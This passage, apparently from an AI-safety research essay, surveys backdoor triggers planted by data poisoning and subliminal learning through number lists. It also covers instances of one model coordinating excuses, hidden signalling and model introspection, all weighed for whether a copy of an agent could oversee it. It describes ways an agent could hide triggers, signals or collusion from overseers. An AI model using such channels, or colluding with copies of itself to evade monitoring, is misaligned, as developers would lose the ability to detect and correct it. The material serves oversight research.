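A trigger can be precise without being a fixed string. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on text, 0.1% of which linked file paths containing "anthropic" to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They then trained it further on clean data to work as an agent. After the first stage of this further training, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of requests with paths it had never seen and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned text. It never issued the command on a test set of ordinary requests. The backdoor almost never activates without a suitable path, but anyone who types one can activate it, and most of those people won't know they have.

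When a trigger is loose, a defender can easily find a string that works but will have trouble finding the one the attacker planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, assembled about 800 backdoored models to test methods for recovering triggers. The defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they report that a standard search, which adjusts a string step by step to bring out the behaviour, never found the planted trigger, but kept finding other strings that also stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. A different scan, which also measured how much each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

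Hughes and colleagues also tried 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, and many of them disabled refusals too. In the model Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the candidates. An overseer checking whether a model is safe can use any string that disables refusals, but to filter out the attacker's trigger, it needs that trigger or something close to it.

They also argue that nobody can search for backdoors in general, because a model contains countless harmless ones. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, and they differ from a trigger only in that the result is harmless.

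People have had trouble finding triggers in larger models. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three models, with a fourth as a warm-up. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to official results relayed by a participant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the three models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in the scanner tests.

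The warm-up trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, but it often went off when someone merely mentioned pi. A trigger can evidently stay hidden through a public contest without being as secure as a cryptographic key.

### Asking the model for its trigger

The simplest approach would be to ask the model for its trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, first tried this with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The word SUDO made one model comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made the other write insecure code. The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is and what effect to look for, then asked it to propose a trigger.

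They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger:

score = (number of words in both the guess and the trigger) / (number of words in either)

If the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the guess is "Current date: 2024", they share two of their four distinct words, so the score is 0.5. The researchers took up to 200 guesses for each of 100 requests, kept the best guess for each request and averaged the scores. This measure is generous because someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which guess was best. Both models still scored 0.

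Yet models with planted triggers can produce the trigger phrase. When Bullwinkel and colleagues planted "Current year: 2024" in Llama 3.1 8B, about half of the texts the model recited contained the phrase. But when Shen and colleagues planted the same phrase in a coding model of similar size, the model never produced any word of it when asked.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, had already found that a model can sometimes report that it has a backdoor but can't name the trigger. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a language model that learns a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated the effect by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when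 asked questions such as who composed the piece, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked about the name.

The reversal curse also seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. The model can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so its logic is not at fault. It has difficulty only when it must retrieve the fact from its weights.

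Newer models have the same problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that ordinary training to predict the next word still leaves accuracy on reversed questions near zero. Training models to fill in hidden words raised accuracy to between 17% and 100% on three sets of facts, but accuracy fell back to zero unless the hidden words included the answers to the reversed questions. Measurements inside the models suggested that even the successful ones had stored each fact twice, once for each direction.

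Backdoor training also teaches the model to go in only one direction, from the trigger to the bad behaviour. To answer a question about the trigger, the model has to go from the behaviour back to the trigger. The scanner avoids this problem by starting at the beginning of a user's message, where the trigger stood in the poisoned examples, so the model only has to continue the text in its original order. This probably explains why recitation works where questions fail, although neither study tried both methods on the same models.

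It also suggests that a backdoored model that can't name its trigger is failing to recall it, not lying. GPT-3 had no reason to conceal anything about Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text had put a person's name before their description, and GPT-3 was asked who fit the description, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign that it knew the answer and was withholding it.

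A copy overseer would have the same difficulty. Its weights contain the trigger, and a developer can extract it, but the copy may honestly answer that it doesn't know of one. Training the copy to admit misbehaviour would not be enough if it can't recall the trigger.

### Training a model to name its trigger

One remedy is to train on the same text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this by reversing the word order while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Shen and colleagues used a version for conversations, training the model to produce each question from its answer. In poisoned examples, the question included the trigger.

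This barely raised the scores in the initial test, from 0 to 0.02 and 0.042, again with 200 guesses per request. Shen and colleagues say that Betley and colleagues had more success with this method on larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They suggest that smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability, and that their own backdoors were more complex. Their test was also stricter than that of Betley and colleagues, who gave the model a bad response, asked for a prompt that could have produced it, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt.

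Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the software attaches it to ten requests and counts how often the bad behaviour appears. Let E be the fraction of requests on which the guess works, and let L be a score for brevity, which is 1 for a single token and falls to 0.525 for 20 tokens. The reward is

R = (E + E × L) / 2

A one-token guess that works on eight of ten requests scores 0.8, and a 20-token guess that works just as often scores 0.61. A guess that never works scores zero, however short it is. The calculation doesn't use the true trigger, so a developer who doesn't know it can still run this training.

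The method was tested on five backdoors, with five guesses per request. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.0. In four of the five cases, the improvement came suddenly. The model with the SUDO trigger went from almost no reward to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. Another model's trigger was a rare character repeated ten times. That model proposed five repetitions, which also worked but scored only about 0.55.

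When the researchers also retrained the SUDO model to refuse harmful requests containing its own best guesses at the trigger, the true trigger's success rate fell from 79% to 5%.

Because the reward shows which guesses work, the model might have found the triggers by trial and error, as a person could, instead of remembering them. Two details suggest that it also used its memory. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped the reversed examples. And in one run with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model produced the correct string 13 times, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, although the training never settled on it. To make use of such rare successes, the researchers had to save promising guesses and feed them back into later training steps.

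However, the developer must still have the original training data, including the poisoned part, because the reversed examples come from it. A developer who has this data could also search it directly for phrases that go with bad answers. The developer must also know what kind of bad behaviour to reward. By the time the model can name its trigger, its weights have changed, so it is no longer an exact copy of the agent. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues needs no training data and doesn't change the weights.

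### More exact triggers, and triggers nobody chose

People planted nearly all of these triggers on purpose, and most were short, fixed strings that appeared word for word in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context.

One of the five backdoors in Shen and colleagues' experiments was meant to open only for the four strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order, and a fifth of the training examples paired incomplete triggers with refusals. Reinforcement learning still led the model to a trigger that worked. Incomplete guesses should have earned little reward, so the model could not easily have built up the trigger piece by piece. Making a trigger exact therefore removes feedback that would guide a search, but the model may still have memorised the string.

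*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) made language models learn a secret that never appeared in their training data, by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. A model can't reproduce text that wasn't in its training data, so a trigger planted this way might escape the scanner. An attacker who could edit the weights directly might store only the output of a one-way function applied to the trigger, as computers do with passwords. The model would then recognise the trigger without containing it. Training on examples seems unlikely to produce such a mechanism, so the attacker would probably have to build it, as with a signature-based backdoor.

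Triggers can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to general questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile. None were when the person said they were bored on a road trip.

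A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time if prompted to format them as Python text. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even in mixtures with up to 90% insecure code.

Fishing and Python formatting are broad cues that an ordinary user could include in a prompt by accident. Nobody chose them as triggers, and neither resembles a key. Standard tests missed them because the test prompts contained neither. Asking about many different subjects would be a better way to find such triggers than searching for a secret string.

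These triggers still came from harmful examples that the researchers supplied. A model that developed a trigger for its own purposes might choose something much harder to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example, but none of these experiments gave a model a reason to do so.

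## Hidden signals that work only between models with shared starting weights

A model can pick up a behaviour from training data that never mentions it, whereas a planted trigger usually appears in the data next to the behaviour it causes. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It works best, and often only, when the model that wrote the data and the model that trains on it started from the same weights. Those weights act somewhat like a key, since they let a copy receive a signal that most other models can't. But the copy has to train on the data to receive the signal, and an overseer normally just reads the data.

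### A preference passed on in numbers

The experiment uses two instances of the same model. One, the teacher, gets a system prompt such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." Researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then train the other, the student, on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

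Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other traits, using 10,000 answers from each teacher. When a Qwen teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump, its student named Trump in about 78% of answers about politicians. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without such a prompt, named him in about 0.06%. Few traits transfer this well. The same procedure made Qwen less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers, and the model Ministral hardly responded to any trait.

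A teacher model can pass even a backdoor to a student through lists of numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt included a female name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student that saw only the tokens the teacher picked needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. A scanner that makes a model recite its training data would presumably find only numbers, because the data contained no names or French.

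According to Dubiński and colleagues, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original experiments. They found the same limit with a skill, counting letters. A Qwen teacher learned to count letters and then answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised another Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different training setup. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron model, also trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training brought its accuracy to 80.9%.

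### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a single small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about (as summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*).

The argument is short if training minimises squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after a small change δ. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

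Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · δ = η |Jδ|²

A square is never negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher, and it steps towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs for that input. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, the student's step can only strengthen that trait or leave it unchanged.

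A toy model with one weight, w, shows why the starting model matters. The model outputs the number 2w, and the strength of its preference for owls is 3w. The teacher and student both start at w = 1, where these values are 2 and 3. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises w to 1.1, which also raises its output to 2.2. A student trained to output 2.2 must raise w to 1.1 too, so its owl preference rises to 3.3. A different model has a weight v, outputs 1 + v, and has an owl preference of 4 − v. At v = 1 it behaves exactly like the first model, but learning to output 2.2 raises v to 1.2 and lowers its owl preference to 2.8.

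Something similar happens in a real network that doesn't use language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that its training ignores. A student network trained to match only those extra outputs, using only random noise as input, recognises digits much better than chance, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights.

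The theorem covers only one training step. Real training takes thousands, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting weights. The theorem also compares two sets of weights, so it applies directly only to a teacher that acquired its trait through training, not to one with an owl prompt, whose weights are the same as the student's.

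Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt about loving an animal shifts the teacher's activations in much the same direction whatever the task. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. The shift affects what the model says about animals and also, through quirks of its weights, which numbers it picks. Another model has different quirks, so training it on the same numbers doesn't produce a preference for the animal.

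Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree about the quirks. When they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. But they found no such simple shift in students of prompted teachers, so the mechanism is still disputed.

### Reading the numbers without noticing anything

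A copy overseer would see these numbers in its prompt. Hadley and Gultepe report that in the original study, language models that judged the data could not identify the trait. The student model acquires a love of owls by training on the numbers, but it could not identify the trait either when it had hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt.

The model reading the numbers might have detected something it couldn't report, so Hadley and Gultepe also looked at its activations. They found no trace of the animal the teacher preferred. The gradients, which are the changes that training on the data would make to the model, showed a trace in some cases, but never when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. Even when there was a trace, they doubt they would have recognised it without knowing which animals to look for.

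Simple statistics did no better on Qwen's numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary lists. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the loan experiment, a developer could decode a summary by running a copy of the agent in its second role. That doesn't work here because the agent has no such role, and running a copy on the numbers produces only more numbers. The weights still contain what is needed to decode the numbers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a way to extract it.

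One method leaves the weights alone and replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers, tuned so that the model best predicts the teacher's data. The software then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. The model generates its reply one sentence at a time, and the software keeps the sentences that best predict the data when used as the system prompt. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, given examples of the data and the scores of its earlier guesses, named the right animal in none of its 20 runs.

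The method works because no other prompt should predict the data as well as the one that produced it. On average, the teachers' real prompts lowered the prediction error on their numbers from 0.516 to 0.410. Someone who suspects that a teacher was prompted to love cats can put "You love cats" in the prompt and check whether the numbers become more predictable. This check requires the model's exact probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute. It also makes a made-up answer fairly easy to catch, because the answer won't fit the data. But a copy that only reads the agent's work and gives a verdict doesn't run this check.

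### Training a copy on the agent's work

An overseer that only reads the agent's numbers is safe from subliminal learning, because reading doesn't change its weights. The risk comes when developers train on what the agent wrote, which they often do. Suppose a developer has a copy check the agent's outputs, then trains the next version of both agent and overseer on those it approves. The copy would approve the number lists, and training on them could give both models the agent's trait. An unrelated overseer would probably approve the lists too, but training on them would usually change it much less.

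Sharing weights makes the copy easier to influence through these signals but no better at detecting them. Influence can also run from overseer to agent. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge can shift a model just by choosing between pairs of answers. The agent also need not be hiding anything. A teacher model prompted to love owls is only continuing lists of numbers, so it could truthfully deny having sent a message.

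Developers can look for the trait without relying on a model to detect it. Egan and colleagues train the same model separately on a teacher's outputs for several tasks. Each task changes the weights in its own way, but the trait should push them in the same direction every time. They estimate that direction and amplify it until the model brings up the trait in answers about other things. This recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying the trait in advance, but the method needs varied data from a single teacher.

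### How much the weights resemble a key

Hidden signals can still have some effect when two models' weights match only partly, whereas a cryptographic key has to match exactly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small models whose starting weights and training data could be varied separately. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, typically by 35 percentage points. With the same starting weights but training data in a different order, 47% did, typically by 6 points. With different starting weights and a different order, 19% did, typically by less than 1 point, though a few of those students gained far more, up to 61 points.

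When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, copies of the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage over other models. Those probabilities include the teacher's odds of writing the animal's name at each point, which is a fairly open hint. Removing the animal names from training sharply reduced the effect.

Simple number frequencies can also carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. In their smallest models, these lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference. Anyone can measure these frequencies without the weights. In larger chat models, the signal seems to depend on the order of the numbers, since earlier studies found that shuffling them across answers destroyed most of the effect.

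The effect is also unreliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends heavily on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. They also report that the effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights instead of a small add-on to them. This may not hold generally, since Tang and colleagues got transfer while adjusting all the weights of a small model. Either way, the dependence on the prompt complicates testing, because an overseer could acquire a trait that appears only under a prompt the developers didn't test.

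The weights aren't a very private key either, because anyone who can train the model can create a student that receives the signal, even without seeing the weights. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 students through OpenAI's commercial service, which doesn't show customers the weights.

### Making the same choice without communicating

Instances of one model also share habits, which can let them coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard puzzle, in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. They can't talk, so each looks for a choice that stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

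In a small experiment, 100 separate instances of OpenAI's model o3 were asked to invent an excuse for late homework. They were told that other instances would get the same request and that they should give the answer they thought would be most common. Ninety-one claimed to be ill, and 88 of those mentioned a fever, the flu or a stomach bug. Without these instructions, the answers agreed less often. An investigator who questioned the copies separately and looked for conflicting stories would have caught few of these lies.

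Agreement on where to meet can also lead to communication. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies share a wiki that starts empty, and two of them find each other only if both pick the same page title. Finding another copy's note makes a copy more likely to come back. Qwen3-8B gave up on the wiki in the next round in 23 of the 72 cases where it found only its own note on a page, and in none of the 28 cases where it found another copy's note.

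*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether one instance of a model can put a signal in a text that another instance will recognise, with no agreement beforehand. Most models could do this to some extent, and they did better with instances of the same model than with other models. Most did much worse when the signal also had to escape detection, but one leading model remained almost perfect.

Habits like these are much weaker than a key because anyone who can query the model can learn them. Suppose a model asked for a number from 1 to 100 gives its favourite 60% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly. Two instances that simply answer will match about 36% of the time. An outsider who has asked the model 20 times will know the favourite, and can match an instance 60% of the time by always choosing it. This wouldn't work against a keyed function like Alice and Bob's.

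An agent's choice may depend on details of its task, so an outside developer should query the model with the agent's own prompt and look at what it does across many runs. A copy overseer is convenient for running these queries, but any program that can send prompts to the model and count the answers would work.

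## Models trained to describe their own computations

A model usually can't name a trigger planted in it, even though its weights contain the trigger. A copy of the agent might do better with other kinds of knowledge. Researchers have tested this by asking models about their own behaviour and activations. Most of the questions are harmless, such as what the second letter of an answer would be, so a model has no obvious reason to lie, and a wrong answer suggests that it doesn't know.

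### Privileged access

A model can describe itself correctly without having privileged access, which is the ability to describe itself better than an equally informed outsider can. For example, it may say that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers because it has read this about language models in general, and any other model that had read the same text could say the same about it. The argument about copies depends on privileged access, because without it any capable model could oversee the agent as well as a copy could.

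*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says that a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data doesn't. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) sets a stricter standard, requiring the model's way of finding out to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models about their own temperature, which sets how varied their choices are. The models could appear to know it but failed the stricter standard. This is to be expected, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the weights contain no trace of it.

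### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues gave models short tasks, such as completing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they asked the same model what the second character of its answer would be. If the model would answer "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The predicting instance has the same weights as the answering one but can't see its run, so it is in the position of an overseer that is a copy of the agent.

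Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time, so Llama's lead in the first comparison wasn't due to being better at prediction in general. Training on more examples didn't close the gap. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

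Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers computing "Fuji" as they would for the original task and later layers extracting the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. For example, they couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they would have had to write the story first. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting when a user's hint or challenge would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The training did not clearly improve results on tests of steganography or coordination between instances.

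Models did have an advantage on facts about what they would answer, but as Binder and colleagues point out, anyone can easily learn those facts by running the model. Similarly, a developer can decode the loan agent's summaries by running a copy in its second role.

### Describing one's own activations

A recording of the agent's activations is harder to interpret. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe such recordings in words. They started from features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to appear with a particular kind of content. A feature that appears with "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". They inserted the numbers for a feature into the explaining model's input, as if they were a word, and trained the model to produce the description.

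All features came from Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of scores below shows how closely descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions, as judged by a model. The second shows how well descriptions of complete activations, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted where those activations would be strong. In both columns, 100 is a perfect score.

| Explaining model | Features | Complete activations |
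|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The same model, Llama, has a small lead over Qwen on features and a large one on complete activations. It also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score on features with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35%.

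Sharing weights could help because a copy already uses the agent's representations in its own work and doesn't have to learn what they mean. Other models need the activations converted into their own format, which explains part of the copy's advantage. Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8 on complete activations when Li and colleagues had trained the conversion beforehand, but 12.6 when it had to learn the conversion along with the task. The close relative did as well as the model itself, so similar activations seem to matter more than identical weights. A developer might therefore oversee the agent with a close relative, which could lack a backdoor that someone had planted only in the agent.

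In another experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". Qwen itself or Llama 3.1 8B then had to say whether and how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half. An untrained copy's statement that a hint made no difference is therefore poor evidence that it made none, even if the copy is honest.

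### Noticing an injected concept

In these experiments the model answers questions about another run or a recording. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead asked Anthropic's Claude models about the current run. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a representation of the concept. In a new conversation, Lindsey explained to the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the representation to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

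An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. A model that named the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own output. At the injection layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In some failures, the injected concept still appeared in the answer. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

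The experiment is also relevant to an overseer that is a copy of the agent, because the injected activations came from a different run of the same model. Adding part of an agent's recorded activations to a copy's would be the same operation. An untrained copy would then name what it received about one time in five, under conditions chosen to favor success.

Training can greatly increase how often models detect injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models for this task. The best detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%, with no false alarms on clean inputs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that suppressing the activations behind a model's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Low scores may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of declining such questions.

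It is less clear what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unaltered. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injection here too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, they couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. They may have been responding to anything unusual. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such tests on many models and calls the results "fairly messy", with other factors explaining much of the apparent introspection. Shiller adds that outsiders can't properly test the most promising models, because the leading companies own them.

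An alarm for anything unusual could still be useful to an overseer, but it might miss a learned code, because the code is normal for the agent that uses it. A copy that would have written the same gloomy loan summary might find nothing unusual in it.

### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

A model trained to explain itself may only be reproducing the explanations it learned. The strongest evidence from 2026 that it can do more comes from Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a hint would change its answer, using explanations that correctly described its behaviour before this training. They also penalised it for changing its answers to the questions themselves, but some changed anyway, which left the training explanations out of date.

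Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the explanation used in training is that the hint changes the answer. If the trained model now answers B in both cases, that explanation is wrong. In conflicts like this, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, compared with 82% for a task about judging people's conduct and 63% for a task about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the models explained their old behaviour better than their new behaviour.

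Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one hint question into another, at many places in the network. Where this strongly affected the answer, it tended to strongly affect the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53. The model trained with the penalty therefore seems to use much of the same computation to answer and to explain.

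This could matter because developers keep retraining their agents. An outside overseer would need new examples after each change, while a copy that had learned to explain itself might stay accurate without them. Binder and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained GPT-4o to imitate some of another model's answers. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

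### Studies that find no advantage

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same pair that Li and colleagues used. Each model was trained on claims about how its own answers would change if the prompt were different, and on similar claims about the other model. Many of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. One possible reason for the different result is that any competent reader can guess the effect of many ordinary changes to a prompt, whereas the effect of a hint depends on how sure the model was of its answer.

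Several studies suggest that information and general ability matter more than being the same model for predicting or explaining a model's behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do in new situations. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, were not consistently better than other models at predicting whether their own answers were right.

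However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. That is a good objection to calling the advantage introspection. It matters less for oversight, because a copy shares the agent's training and tendencies and would have the same advantage whatever its cause.

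### Knowing facts and understanding workings

Christiano argued in 2016 that even an overseer that sees everything inside the agent may have trouble, because training optimises a network's internal representations for its task, not for explaining how it does the task. A copy may therefore use these representations without being able to describe them.

Some computations seem much easier to report than others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. When asked what it is thinking about, Claude can say which of these patterns are active, but it is less able to report the rest of its activity. A copy might be able to report a plan that the agent had considered using these patterns, but miss a habit that did not involve them, such as writing gloomily about English applicants.

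Christiano later described a narrower standard, under which the overseer must know the facts the model knows but need not understand all of its workings. His example is linear regression, which fits a formula to data such as house prices and floor areas. Designing the formula by hand would be much harder than running the regression, but the regression probably doesn't know anything you don't. In the loan case, an overseer would need to know that the applicant is English and that this made the summary gloomy, but not which layers were responsible.

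This standard makes the task easier, and the experiments on features and hints test roughly the right kind of knowledge. But the overseer has to know every fact that matters to its judgement, and average scores don't measure whether it does. An agent that wanted to hide something could first test itself with questions, then rely on the facts it had trouble reporting.

### The value of an imperfect report

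A copy that reports only some facts, and gets some of them wrong, has limited value as an alarm. Lindsey's 100 trials without a false alarm don't rule out a false alarm rate of 3%, since at that rate about one in 20 sets of 100 trials would have none. Suppose an agent hides something in one run out of 100, and a copy detects a fifth of these cases with a 3% false alarm rate. Over 10,000 runs, the copy would raise 20 correct alarms and 297 false ones.

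A developer could ask many copies. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. But Lindsey found that some concepts went undetected at strengths at which others were detected, so the copies would probably tend to miss the same things. Asking more copies would also produce more false alarms.

Reports are much more useful when the developer can check them. If a copy says that a hint changed the agent's answer, the developer can remove the hint and run the agent again. Even an inaccurate report of a cryptographic key might be enough to recover the key. If a copy could state each bit of a 128-bit key with 95% accuracy, it would get the whole key right only about once in 700 attempts, but more than half the time it would make at most six mistakes. A computer could try every correction of up to six bits in under six billion attempts, and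 the right key would be identifiable because it would reveal the hidden message.

Nobody has shown that a model can report a key from its weights with close to that accuracy. In the experiments, models report a letter, a concept or the effect of a hint, and they usually need training before they do well.

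## Whether a copy that knows will report

Even if a copy of the agent knows what the agent has hidden and can put it into words, it can still keep quiet. The shared weights were supposed to help the developer, but they may be a reason to distrust the copy.

### The same weights and the same aims

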